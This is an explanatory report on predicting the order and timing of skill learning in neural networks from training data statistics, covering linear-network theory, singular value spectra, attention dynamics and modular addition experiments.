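# Can the order in which a neural network learns skills be predicted from its training data?

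## What it would mean to predict the order of learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Networks often learn abilities one after another during training, some of them suddenly. A language model, for instance, learns to copy early and learns multistep arithmetic late. Its developer has the training data before training begins, so a practical question is whether the developer can predict from the data what the model will learn, in which order, and when.

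The order in which the largest models learn skills mostly can't be predicted from their training data. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly, says that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why general-purpose models acquire new capabilities. For some very simple networks, a formula can predict the order. Much current research falls between these extremes. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a general theory of training is taking shape. They hope it will yield predictive tools for designing datasets and firmer foundations for safety work.

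### Training, skills and emergence times

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. For a language model, it is high when the model gives little probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. Gradient descent computes, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, changes all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats. In symbols, θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ(t) is the weights at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

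Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of prediction to the complexity of training rather than to hidden information. A developer can record every weight and gradient, so anyone can find the result of training by running it. A useful forecast therefore has to take less compute than the run, or be made before the run reaches the predicted result.

Developers mostly watch the loss, which is a poor guide to skills. Training runs may cost millions of dollars, as Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, yet the loss declines smoothly while the model acquires quite different skills at sudden transition points. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained one network on 64 small logic puzzles together. The loss on each puzzle dropped abruptly, but the weighted average of all 64 fell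 gradually, over a period 22.6 times as long as the typical drop on a single puzzle.

To find the order in which a network learns skills, researchers have to test for each skill separately. In this report, a skill is an ability that can be measured on its own, such as copying a repeated phrase or solving one type of puzzle. This deliberately narrow definition works well for puzzles but poorly for "reasoning", and a single test does not necessarily isolate a single mechanism inside the network.

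Researchers usually run the tests on checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training. A skill's emergence time is the first training step, or token count, at which the skill passes a stated threshold. Its precision depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, which was roughly 20 billion tokens for Liu, Sun and colleagues. The choice of threshold can change the order in which skills emerge.

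### Finding the strongest pattern in a table

Data statistics are quantities one can compute from the training data alone, such as how often a word occurs or how often two words occur together. An example with four animals and three features is enough to show the statistics that matter most for the order of learning.

| | Wings | Feathers | Gills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sparrow | 1 | 1 | 0 |
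| Eagle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trout | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a network sees one animal's name at a time, each equally often, and has to output that animal's features.

The analysis starts with the features alone. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Wings and feathers always occur together and have a covariance of 3/16, while wings and gills never occur together and have a covariance of −3/16. The covariances of all pairs of features form a square matrix. Its eigenvectors are separate directions in the data, and the eigenvalue λ of each is the amount of variation along it. Here a single direction (wings and feathers up, gills down) accounts for all the variation, so its eigenvalue is 9/16 and the other two are zero.

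A network must also connect inputs to outputs. The relevant statistic for this is the input-output correlation, which is the average, over all examples, of each input multiplied by each output. A quarter of the examples show a robin, and robins have wings, so the correlation between robin and wings is 1/4. Together, these correlations form a matrix equal to the table above divided by four. Singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into pairs of patterns, one over the inputs and one over the outputs, and gives each pair a strength, called its singular value s.

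The strongest pair matches the three birds with wings and feathers, which form the block of ones in the corner of the table. Its singular value is √6/4, or about 0.61. The next pair matches trout with gills and has a singular value of 0.25. The third singular value is 0. Each such pair is called a mode, as is each eigenvector of a covariance matrix. A mode is one direction of variation in the data, and its strength is the singular value s or the eigenvalue λ. The spectrum is the list of these strengths from largest to smallest, here 0.61, 0.25 and 0.

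In some networks, the spectrum sets the order of learning. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) solved the training equations for a deep linear network, which stacks layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them. When the initial weights are small and the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, the network learns strong modes before weak ones, each in a time roughly proportional to 1/s. They used a similar table, with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and the network learns to distinguish animals from plants before it learns to distinguish the canary from the salmon.

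Trained on the table above, such a network would output wings for a robin well before it output gills for a trout, even though robins and trout appear equally often. This is because the sparrow and eagle examples push the same weights in the same direction as the robin examples. Frequency also affects the order, since the trout mode would be the stronger one if trout made up more than about 45% of the examples.

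### Whether, in what order, and when

A forecast might be about whether a skill appears at all, where it comes in the order, or when it appears. These questions are more independent than one might expect.

Sometimes the training data determine whether a network learns a skill at all. Saxe and colleagues placed a category (a set of objects that tend to share a set of features) in random noise and derived a score for it from its size, the size of the dataset and the ratio of signal to noise. A deep linear network learns the category only if the score exceeds 1. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 features and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 objects and 40 features scores about 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 objects and 30 features scores about 0.71, so the network never learns it.

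Chance also plays a part in language models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a public family of language models with 154 checkpoints per run. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million weights, and each had ten runs that started from different random weights (different "seeds"). On a simple test of repeating a sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten runs succeeded, but at scattered times. The test was a single prompt, so the exact times deserve little weight. Still, no statistic of the training corpus could have distinguished the seeds that succeeded from those that failed, because they all trained on the same corpus.

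The order in which a network learns skills can be more stable than the timing. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found the same sequence of stages across seeds and configurations. Their models first learned where the equals signs and commas go, and soon afterwards that combining two elements of a group gives another element of that group. But the order is stable only if something in the data determines it. Baherwani and colleagues also trained small networks on a task in which every output depends on exactly three of sixteen inputs, so no output has an obvious reason to be learned first. Networks with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders.

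A predicted order is usually scored with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which runs from 1 (the two orderings agree completely) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (one is the reverse of the other). With no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of skills and d is the gap between a skill's predicted and actual rank. If a forecaster expects A, B, C, D and the network learns A, C, B, D, then ρ = 0.8. With only four skills, this is weak evidence that the forecaster can predict the order, because a random guess does at least as well one time in six. In the 64-puzzle experiment, where the puzzles differed in frequency but matched in complexity, Minniti and colleagues found ρ = −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The minus sign means that the network tended to learn more frequent puzzles sooner.

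Rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps, so a forecaster cannot use it to estimate how long to wait. It can also be high for a warning that comes too late to use. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that differed only in their seed. Each learned to continue a repeated sequence somewhere between step 5,650 and step 7,400. Two warning signs ranked the runs equally well, both with a ρ of 0.977 (calculated here across runs rather than skills). The formation of a "previous-token head", a component that brings information from each token to the one after it, preceded the skill by a median of 975 steps. A drop of the training loss below a threshold preceded it by 50 steps, when the change was already under way. The amount of training between a forecast and the event is called the lead time, and without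 it, it is hard to judge from ρ whether anyone could have acted on the warning.

### Three grades of forecast

Forecasts also differ in the information they need. A *data-only* forecast uses statistics of the data and settings that the developer picks before training, such as the learning rate and the size of the initial weights. Deep linear networks allow this kind of forecast. It is the most valuable kind because the developer can still change the data.

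A *calibrated* forecast adds a constant fitted on an earlier skill or an earlier run. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how fast a network learns each of several puzzles. Its curves had the right shape, but the predicted learning was about 22 times too fast, because the idealised model has the solution to each puzzle built in and a real network has to learn it. After the researchers fitted that one factor on a network with a single puzzle, the corrected formula predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of five puzzles.

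An *in-run* forecast uses signals from inside the training run, as Howe did with the previous-token head. Such a signal can be misleading about whether a skill will appear. In ten runs whose data contained no repetition, the skill could not develop and the head never formed, so there were no false alarms. But in another artificial language, where looking at the previous token also helps with ordinary prediction, Howe blocked the skill in ten runs and the head formed in all of them, giving ten false alarms.

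A forecast can use information of more than one grade. Howe's rule adds 975 steps, a number that came from earlier runs, to the step at which the head forms in the current run. A forecast takes the grade of the latest information it needs, so Howe's forecast is in-run.

| | Does the skill appear? | In what order? | At what time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-only | Saxe and colleagues: category score above 1 | Saxe and colleagues: strongest mode first | Saxe and colleagues: roughly 1/s |
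| Calibrated | – | Nam and colleagues: most frequent puzzle first | Nam and colleagues: formula with one fitted factor |
| In-run | Howe: reliable in one language, not in another | – | Howe: median lead of 975 steps |

Every later case has a place on this grid.

### Separable skills

Most of the exact results rely on the strong assumption that skills are separable, meaning that progress on one skill does not change the updates that build another. Each skill can then have its own learning curve.

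Two of the puzzles in the idealised model of Nam and colleagues meet this requirement. In each puzzle, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even, and a label in the input identifies the puzzle. No input belongs to two puzzles. Each puzzle also has its own pair of weights in the model, so the loss is a sum of terms with no weights in common, and the equation for one puzzle does not contain the weights of another. A real network shares its weights among puzzles, so it can meet the requirement only approximately.

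Turning "run" into "running" and turning "run" into "RUNNING", two tasks from Liu, Sun and colleagues, are not separable, because whatever a model learns about the first leaves less to learn for the second. Minniti and colleagues model the time to learn a skill as proportional to κ/p, where p is how often the skill is needed in the data and κ is how hard it is given what the network has already learned. κ is constant for separable skills but changes during training for dependent ones, so a forecaster who knows only the frequencies can get the order wrong. In an experiment by Minniti and colleagues, some puzzles ("children") built on the answers to others ("parents"). When child puzzles were 1.1 times as common as parent puzzles, the network learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, it learned most of the children first, apparently by solving them directly without using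 the parents.

Even unrelated skills can interfere. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two independent puzzles, one ten times as frequent as the other. They used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately. The rare puzzle took about twice as long to learn as the common one, rather than the ten times as long expected from frequency alone, and progress on it was rapid only once the network had finished learning the common one. They attribute this to the common puzzle's gradient, which determines the direction of nearly every rescaled step while it is large. Plain gradient descent adds the two gradients, so in their simplified model the two skills are learned independently under plain gradient descent but not under Adam.

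## Linear networks, where the order can be calculated exactly

Deep linear networks are the clearest case of separable skills because, under a few conditions, their modes don't affect one another. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived a formula for each mode's learning curve, which makes it possible to forecast learning from the data alone.

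### From weights to modes

The simplest such network multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W₁, then multiplies the result by a second matrix W₂. Its output is ŷ = W₂W₁x. A single matrix W = W₂W₁ would compute the same function, so the second layer adds no new abilities, but it does change how the network learns.

The loss is the squared error, ½‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the correct output. After each example, gradient descent changes the two layers by

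ΔW₁ = η W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ

ΔW₂ = η (y − ŷ)(W₁x)ᵀ

where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. Each change contains the other layer's weights, so both changes are tiny while both layers are close to zero.

With a small learning rate η, the weights barely move during one pass through the P training examples. One can then add up the changes over the whole pass and treat training as a smooth motion, an approximation called gradient flow:

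τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁Q)

τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁Q)W₁ᵀ

Time t counts passes through the data, and τ = 1/(Pη) sets the time scale of learning. C is the input-output correlation matrix, as in the table of animals, and Q is the matrix of correlations among the inputs themselves. The individual examples affect the equations only through C and Q, so two datasets with the same C and Q give the same training run from the same initial weights, even if their examples differ.

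Saxe and colleagues then assume the inputs are whitened, which means that all of them vary equally and no two are correlated. This makes Q the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged, so the equations depend on the data only through C.

Singular value decomposition writes C as USVᵀ. The columns of V are the input patterns, the columns of U are the output patterns, and S is zero except for the singular values on its diagonal. The weights can be rewritten in terms of these patterns, as W₁ = RM₁Vᵀ and W₂ = UM₂Rᵀ, where R is any rotation of the hidden layer (the numbers that pass between W₁ and W₂). U, V and R then cancel out of the equations:

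τ dM₁/dt = M₂ᵀ(S − M₂M₁)

τ dM₂/dt = (S − M₂M₁)M₁ᵀ

S has nothing off its diagonal. If M₁ and M₂ also start with nothing off theirs, they stay that way, and the matrix equations split into one small pair of equations for each mode. For a mode with singular value s, let c be its strength in the first layer and d its strength in the second:

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

The product cd is the network's current strength on the mode, and s is the target strength. Each layer grows at a rate proportional to the other layer's strength, and no other mode appears in either equation.

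These equations also imply that c² − d² never changes. If both layers start close to zero, this difference is close to zero throughout training, so c and d stay nearly equal. Setting c = d and writing a for their product leaves a single equation:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows until it fills its habitat. While a is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and it levels off as it approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve:

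a(t) = sE / (E − 1 + s/a₀), where E = exp(2st/τ) and a₀ is the starting strength.

The time to reach any strength a is

t = (τ/2s) ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

A mode that starts at a tiny strength ε therefore comes within ε of its full strength after a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). The logarithm varies slowly with s, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

### An example with three modes

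Suppose the data have three modes, with singular values 4, 2 and 1, and each starts at a strength of 0.001. A mode reaches half its final strength when a = s/2, and the formula then reduces to (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). For the strongest mode this is τ ln(3999)/8, or about 1.04τ. The table gives the times for all three modes in units of τ, both for this starting strength and for one a thousand times smaller.

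| Singular value | Half strength, start 0.001 | 10% to 90% of full strength | Half strength, start 0.000001 | 10% to 90% of full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.76 to 1.31 | 1.90 | 1.63 to 2.17 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.35 to 2.45 | 3.63 | 3.08 to 4.18 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 2.35 to 4.55 | 6.91 | 5.81 to 8.01 |

If learning time were exactly proportional to 1/s, the times would be in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. The ratio is 1 : 1.83 : 3.33 with the larger start and 1 : 1.91 : 3.64 with the smaller start, because the logarithm is a little bigger for the stronger modes.

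The smaller start roughly doubles the wait but leaves the length of each transition unchanged. The weakest mode takes 2.2τ to go from 10% to 90% in both cases. With the larger start, the weakest mode passes 10% slightly before the middle mode reaches 90%, so the two transitions overlap. With the smaller start, about 1.6τ passes between the two transitions, and almost nothing happens during that time.

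The loss follows the same pattern because each mode contributes ½(s − a)² to it. It starts near 10.5, falls to 2.5 once the network has learned the first mode, then to 0.5, and finally to zero. When a starts small for every mode, these levels become long plateaus with sharp drops between them, which is called stagewise learning. At each plateau the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction, here the direction of the next mode.

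The formula also gives times for the table of animals, where each animal made up a quarter of the examples. Q is then a quarter of the identity matrix, which raises the final strength of every mode fourfold but doesn't affect the early growth rate. From a start of 0.001, the network half-learns the birds' wings and feathers at about 6.4τ and the trout's gills at about 13.8τ.

A forecast of the order is much less reliable when two singular values are close. Modes with s = 2 and s = 1.9 reach half strength at 1.90τ and 1.99τ, a gap of 0.09τ between transitions that each last more than a full τ. Real networks start from random weights, so the modes don't all start at the same strength. If the mode with s = 1.9 started 40% stronger than the mode with s = 2, the network would learn it first. A mode with s = 1 would have to start about 22 times stronger than the mode with s = 2 for the network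 to learn it first. The order is more reliable when the modes start smaller. With a starting strength of 0.000001, the mode with s = 1 would have to start about 700 times stronger.

The predicted learning times depend more on the starting value a₀ than the predicted order does. If a forecaster guesses a₀ ten times too high, the network learns the weakest mode about 1.15τ later than predicted, but the predicted order is still correct as long as the guess is off by the same factor for every mode.

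### A network with one layer

In a network with a single matrix of weights, a mode's strength b follows a simpler equation:

τ db/dt = s − b

The strength no longer appears as a factor on the right-hand side, so growth is fastest at the beginning, with no initial delay. Starting from near zero, every mode reaches half strength at about 0.69τ, whatever its singular value. The three modes in the example come within 0.001 of full strength after 8.3τ, 7.6τ and 6.9τ, so the strongest finishes last because it has the most to grow.

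One-layer networks can also learn in a predictable order. If the inputs aren't whitened, a one-layer network learns fastest along the directions in which they vary most. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) covers a case in which the input correlations and the input-output correlations have the same patterns and proportional strengths. In that case, the time to learn a mode is nearly inversely proportional to the mode's strength in both one-layer and deep models.

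Adding more layers doesn't change the order. Saxe and colleagues showed that with L weight matrices and suitable initial weights, the equation becomes τ da/dt = L a^(2 − 2/L) (s − a), which gives the one-layer equation for L = 1 and the logistic equation for L = 2. With three or more layers, the wait from a small start is still proportional to 1/s, but it grows as a power of 1/a₀ rather than logarithmically, so the predicted time is much more sensitive to the initial weights.

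### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe and colleagues used the same solution in their study of semantic development to explain why a network learns broad categories first. Their table describes a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose using seven features: one shared by all four, one shared by the animals, one shared by the plants, and one unique to each item. The table's singular values are in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1. The strongest mode represents what all four items have in common, the second separates animals from plants, and the last two separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. By the 1/s rule, the network needs about 60% as long to learn the animal–plant distinction as the finer ones. The two finer distinctions have equal singular values, so the data give no reason to expect either of them first.

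To show that this holds beyond a small table, they analysed artificial data that mimic evolution. Each feature starts with a random value at the root of a tree and passes down the branches, with a small chance of flipping at each step. The items are the tips of the tree, and those that separated recently share most of their features. The modes of such data correspond to splits in the tree, and broader splits have larger singular values.

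When the tree has many branches at each split, the time to learn a level is proportional to √(M/Δ), where M is the number of nodes at that level and Δ is how much more similar two items are if their nearest common ancestor is at that level rather than one level higher. If every node had nine branches and Δ were the same at every level, each level would take three times as long to learn as the one above it.

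This account reproduces several findings on child development. Children generally learn broad distinctions before finer ones, and their knowledge can change little for long periods before it reorganises abruptly. The network's S-shaped curves have both properties. Children also generalise more narrowly as they grow older. A young child who learns that one animal is warm-blooded may extend this to distantly related animals, while an older child extends it only to close relatives. The network does the same because its internal representations of different items start out similar and become more distinct as it learns more modes.

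Children sometimes hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, for example that worms have bones. The network makes errors of this kind too, though a one-layer network never does. After it has learned the animal–plant mode but not the canary–salmon mode, it treats the two animals alike and gives each a score of 0.5 for being able to fly. When it learns the canary–salmon mode, the canary's score rises to 1 and the salmon's falls to 0. The total error never increases during training, but the error on whether the salmon can fly rises before it falls.

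The example also shows how a mode differs from a skill. The network's answer to whether a canary can fly rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1 as it learns three modes. With a threshold of 0.4, this skill emerges with the animal–plant distinction, but with a threshold of 0.9 it emerges only with the canary–salmon distinction.

The agreement with child development is qualitative, and one related finding doesn't fit the tree model. People are quickest to name things at an intermediate level, "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin", while the tree data always give the broadest level the advantage. Saxe and colleagues produced an intermediate advantage by making the intermediate categories in the data strongly unlike one another, which gave those categories the largest singular values. Whether a linear network learns broad distinctions first therefore depends on how its training data are structured.

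### What each assumption does

Whitening removes the correlations among inputs, but the calculation needs only a weaker condition, that the input patterns in V are also the directions along which the inputs vary independently. If the inputs have variance q along a mode, the equation becomes τ da/dt = 2a(s − qa). The early growth rate still depends only on s, so the strongest mode is still learned first. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) uses the same condition on the inputs, and shows that adding bias terms (adjustable constants in the network's layers) substantially changes early learning on a hierarchical task.

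Saxe and colleagues found in 2013 that this condition holds approximately for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Where it fails, the modes mix. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) describes two phases of learning in a network with one output. In the first, both layers grow along the direction of the input-output correlation, which is the true solution multiplied by the covariance of the inputs, so the network initially learns a version of this solution skewed towards the inputs that vary most.

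Small initial weights separate the stages in time. A network that starts far from zero learns all the singular values simultaneously, and faster, as Wendin and Altafini (2025) review in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. Small initial weights also make it reasonable to ignore interactions between modes. The exact solution requires M₁ and M₂ to have only zeros off their diagonals, which is never true of random weights, but the off-diagonal terms decay during training. In the 2013 simulations with small random weights, the formula was a good approximation, although competition between the modes delayed learning somewhat.

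When the layers are balanced, meaning c = d, the two equations reduce to one. With a slight imbalance, the learning time is still roughly proportional to 1/s, but a large imbalance removes the ordering. In general, τ da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a). If one layer starts much stronger than any singular value, c² + d² is nearly constant and the same for every mode, so all modes learn on the same schedule, as in a one-layer network. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) extends the exact solutions to layers that start unequal by a set amount.

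C and Q are sufficient because the network is linear. Linearity is also the most restrictive assumption, because a linear network can learn only what shows up in the correlations. In an odd-or-even puzzle on three random bits, like those of Nam and colleagues, no single bit correlates with the answer, so every singular value is zero and the network never learns the puzzle. The formula may still be useful for nonlinear networks on tasks that a linear network can learn. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues trained a nonlinear network to produce 1,000 tree-structured features for each of 32 items, and its modes followed the predicted curves reasonably well. They warned that this probably depends on the task.

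The data must also stay the same, because s is constant only if C is. If a developer changes the mixture partway through, each mode continues from its current strength towards a new target, and the forecaster has to restart the calculation from there. The solution doesn't cover a network that has already learned much of the material when training starts, because its layers may be unbalanced and its modes may already interact.

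Finally, the smooth equations hold only for plain gradient descent with small steps. The learning rate has to be well below 1/(s₁P), where s₁ is the largest singular value, so it must be smaller when patterns are stronger or there are more examples. With orthogonalised updates instead, which *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses, all modes grow at the same rate and the weaker ones finish first.

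### Noise from stochastic gradient descent

Developers usually compute the gradient from a small random batch of the data at each step, rather than from all of it. This method, called stochastic gradient descent, adds a small random error to each update, which could in principle change the order in which the network learns the modes.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that they don't. They added a random term to the equations and showed that each mode still has its own equation if the layers stay balanced and the modes don't interact. In a two-layer network with error-free labels, the variance of the random term is proportional to a²(s − a)², so it is close to zero before the network starts learning a mode and after it finishes.

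In a six-layer network with five modes, stochastic gradient descent learned the modes in the same order as ordinary gradient descent but took longer. The theory's conditions held only approximately in the experiments, where most interactions between modes were small but not zero.

The timing was much harder to predict. In one comparison, real stochastic gradient descent took about 200 units of time to learn every mode, while a simulation of the continuous equations, with the noise included, took about 30. The equations gave the right order but underestimated the training time by a factor of nearly seven. Correcting the error would require a measurement from an earlier run, which would make the timing forecast calibrated rather than data-only.

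The noise can also be used during training to detect that a mode is nearly learned, because its variance along the mode peaks when the mode reaches half strength in a two-layer network and 60% in a four-layer one. The peak gives little warning, since under gradient flow a mode in a two-layer network needs only another 1.1τ/s to go from half strength to 90%. Random errors in the labels can also remove the peak. In a two-layer network, this happens when the standard deviation of the errors is more than half the mode's singular value, so as the errors grow, the weakest modes lose their peaks first.

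## Nonlinear networks and attention, where stages remain but the cause can change

In a deep linear network with small initial weights, the singular values of the data cause the stages of learning and set their order. Many nonlinear and attention-based networks show the same long plateaus and sudden drops in loss. But their stages can have a different cause, so the singular values don't always predict the order.

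### Small networks inside large ones

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a single account of these stages for several types of network. It treats a layer as a sum of similar units. In an ordinary layer, a unit is a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually applies a nonlinear function to it. In a convolutional layer, a unit is a kernel, a small pattern of weights that the network applies at every position of an image. In an attention layer, a unit is an attention head, which moves information between tokens.

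Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that a wide network contains the solutions of narrower ones. Suppose a network with one neuron has reached the best fit that one neuron allows, so its gradient is zero. A network with two neurons computes the same function if both neurons copy the original input weights and split the original output weight between them, say 30% and 70%. The paper proves that the gradient of the wider network is also zero there. Under mild conditions, this point is a saddle, because the loss falls once the two neurons start to differ in the right way.

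Some patterns in the weights also persist during training. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so under gradient flow they stay identical. In many networks, a neuron whose weights are all zero stays at zero. A network with 100 neurons can therefore have an effective width of 1, meaning it behaves like a network with one neuron.

A stage of learning can then begin with the network near a saddle, where its effective width is h and the loss is flat. When one more unit breaks away from the pattern, the effective width rises to h + 1, and the loss drops until the network reaches a solution that h + 1 units can express. If that solution doesn't fit the data, it is another saddle, and the next plateau begins. Early solutions are simple in a sense that depends on the architecture. They have low rank (few independent patterns) in a linear network, few kernels in a convolutional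 network, few heads in an attention network, and few kinks in a ReLU network, whose neurons output zero for negative inputs.

The proofs show that such paths exist, but a random disturbance could make many units start growing at once. Training stays near a path only if something makes one unit, or one pattern shared by all units, grow much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues found two things that can do this in two-layer networks, though their argument for this is partly heuristic.

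### Stages caused by the data or by the initial weights

In a linear network, the data cause the stages because stronger modes grow faster, and they do so in all neurons together. If the initial weights have size ε, by the time the strongest mode reaches a size of about 1, everything else is about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values. With ε = 0.001 and s₂ half as large as s₁, this is about 0.03, so the network is close to an effective width of 1.

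In linear attention, the initial weights cause the stages. An attention head compares tokens using two sets of weights, called queries and keys, and a third set determines what information the head passes on. Linear attention leaves out softmax, the nonlinear function that standard attention applies to these comparisons. The comparison is still quadratic in the weights because it multiplies query weights by key weights, and this changes how a head grows.

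Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with the equation dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). Suppose two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009. When the larger one reaches 1, the smaller one is only at 0.08. With exponential growth at equal rates, it would have reached 0.9. A slight initial advantage is therefore enough for one head to grow large while the other is still small, even if the data give both heads the same growth equation.

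Zhang and colleagues tested the difference on data with three modes whose strengths they could adjust.

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| Make the three strengths equal | Only the initial plateau remains | Plateaus get shorter but remain |
| Add more units | Little effect | Plateaus get shorter |

Extra heads shorten the plateaus because the starting sizes of the heads lie closer together when there are more of them.

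The spectrum and the typical size of the initial weights are therefore enough to forecast the stages of a linear network. For linear attention, forecasting both the number and the length of the plateaus also requires the particular random weights that the run starts from. These are available before training but differ from seed to seed, so each forecast holds for one run only.

The trained weights give some evidence of what caused the stages. Stages caused by the data leave low-rank weights, in which many units share a few patterns. Stages caused by the initial weights leave sparse weights, in which a few units have large weights and the rest have weights near zero.

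Stages can occur without small initial weights. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks with large weights that were almost low-rank, and the loss fell immediately, then went through plateaus and drops. Small weights also don't always produce stages. Neurons with the tanh function (a smooth S-shaped curve) develop nearly rank-one weights early on, but this pattern doesn't generally persist, so Zhang and colleagues don't expect tanh networks to move from saddle to saddle in general.

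### Which unit becomes active next

A theory of timing has to combine the effects of the data and the initial weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) does this for two-layer networks with small initial weights. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are so small that they barely affect the output, and active ones, which produce nearly all of it.

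During a plateau, the active neurons have already reached their best fit. What remains is the residual r(x), the correct output minus the network's current output. Each dormant neuron has a utility, which measures how well its own output fᵢ matches the residual:

Uᵢ = average over the data of fᵢ(x) · r(x)

Each dormant neuron changes independently of the others. Its weights first turn towards a direction with high utility, then grow at a rate that depends on that utility. The turning is faster than the growth because the weights are so small. If θᵢ is the neuron's list of weights and ‖θᵢ‖ its length, then

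d‖θᵢ‖/dt = η m ‖θᵢ‖^(m−1) Uᵢ

where η is the learning rate and Uᵢ is the utility of the weights rescaled to length 1. The number m counts how many weights multiply together in the neuron's output. It is 2 for a neuron in a linear network and 3 for a linear attention head.

Adding up m·Uᵢ over time gives the neuron's accumulated utility. The neuron becomes active when its accumulated utility reaches cᵢ/η, where the threshold cᵢ depends only on its initial length:

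cᵢ = ln(1/‖θᵢ(0)‖) if m = 2

cᵢ = (‖θᵢ(0)‖^(2−m) − 1)/(m − 2) if m > 2

The jump time is when the first dormant neuron reaches its threshold. The active neurons, including the new one, then adjust together to a new best fit, which produces the drop in the loss. The new residual gives the remaining dormant neurons new utilities, and the process repeats. Occasionally an active neuron shrinks back to dormancy during the adjustment.

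The thresholds explain why the initial weights matter so much more in attention. With m = 2, two units with initial lengths of 0.001 and 0.002 have thresholds of 6.9 and 6.2, so the larger unit's threshold is 10% lower. With m = 3, the thresholds are 999 and 499, so the larger unit becomes active first even if its utility is only slightly more than half the other's.

The data still determine which directions have high utility. In a linear network, the highest utility available is half the largest remaining singular value, which gives the 1/s rule again. Kunin and colleagues also analysed linear attention on a task where the network must infer a linear rule from examples in its input. With each drop in the loss, the network learned one more eigenvector of the input covariance, starting with the one with the largest eigenvalue λ, and the highest utility was proportional to λ². So in this task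 the spectrum predicts the order of learning, even though the timing depends on the heads' initial weights. If two eigenvalues are equal, the spectrum doesn't predict which eigenvector is learned first, but the heads can still start growing rapidly at different times because their initial sizes differ.

Kunin and colleagues prove that their procedure matches gradient flow as the initial weights approach zero, but their proof covers only diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own pair of weights. For fully connected linear networks, they state the predicted sequence as a conjecture and support it with simulations.

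### Modular addition

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 20 positions, numbered 0 to 19, 13 + 9 = 2. Researchers have often found that networks trained on this task represent numbers as waves around the clock. Kunin and colleagues used their method to predict which waves a network learns first.

A template of 20 values arranged in a circle represented the number 0, and the same template rotated by *a* places represented every other number *a*. Given the templates for *a* and *b*, the network had to output the template for *a* + *b*. Each of its 18 neurons squared a weighted sum of the inputs. The template for 0 was a sum of three cosine waves that complete 1, 3 and 5 cycles around the circle. Their Fourier coefficients, which measure each wave's strength in the template, were 10, 5 and 2.5.

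Kunin and colleagues prove that a dormant neuron's utility is highest when all its weights form waves at the template's strongest frequency. There are no other local maxima, so almost every starting point leads there. The maximum utility is √(2/(27p³)) · C³, where p is the number of positions and C is the wave's coefficient. For the three waves, this gives about 3.0, 0.38 and 0.048. Once the network has learned the strongest wave, that wave drops out of the residual and the second strongest has the highest utility.

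The network should therefore learn the waves in order of their coefficients, largest first. The trained network did so, learning the waves with 1, 3 and 5 cycles in turn. The theory also gives the height of each plateau, because learning a wave lowers the loss by C²/p. Here the loss should start at 6.56, then fall to 1.56, 0.31 and zero.

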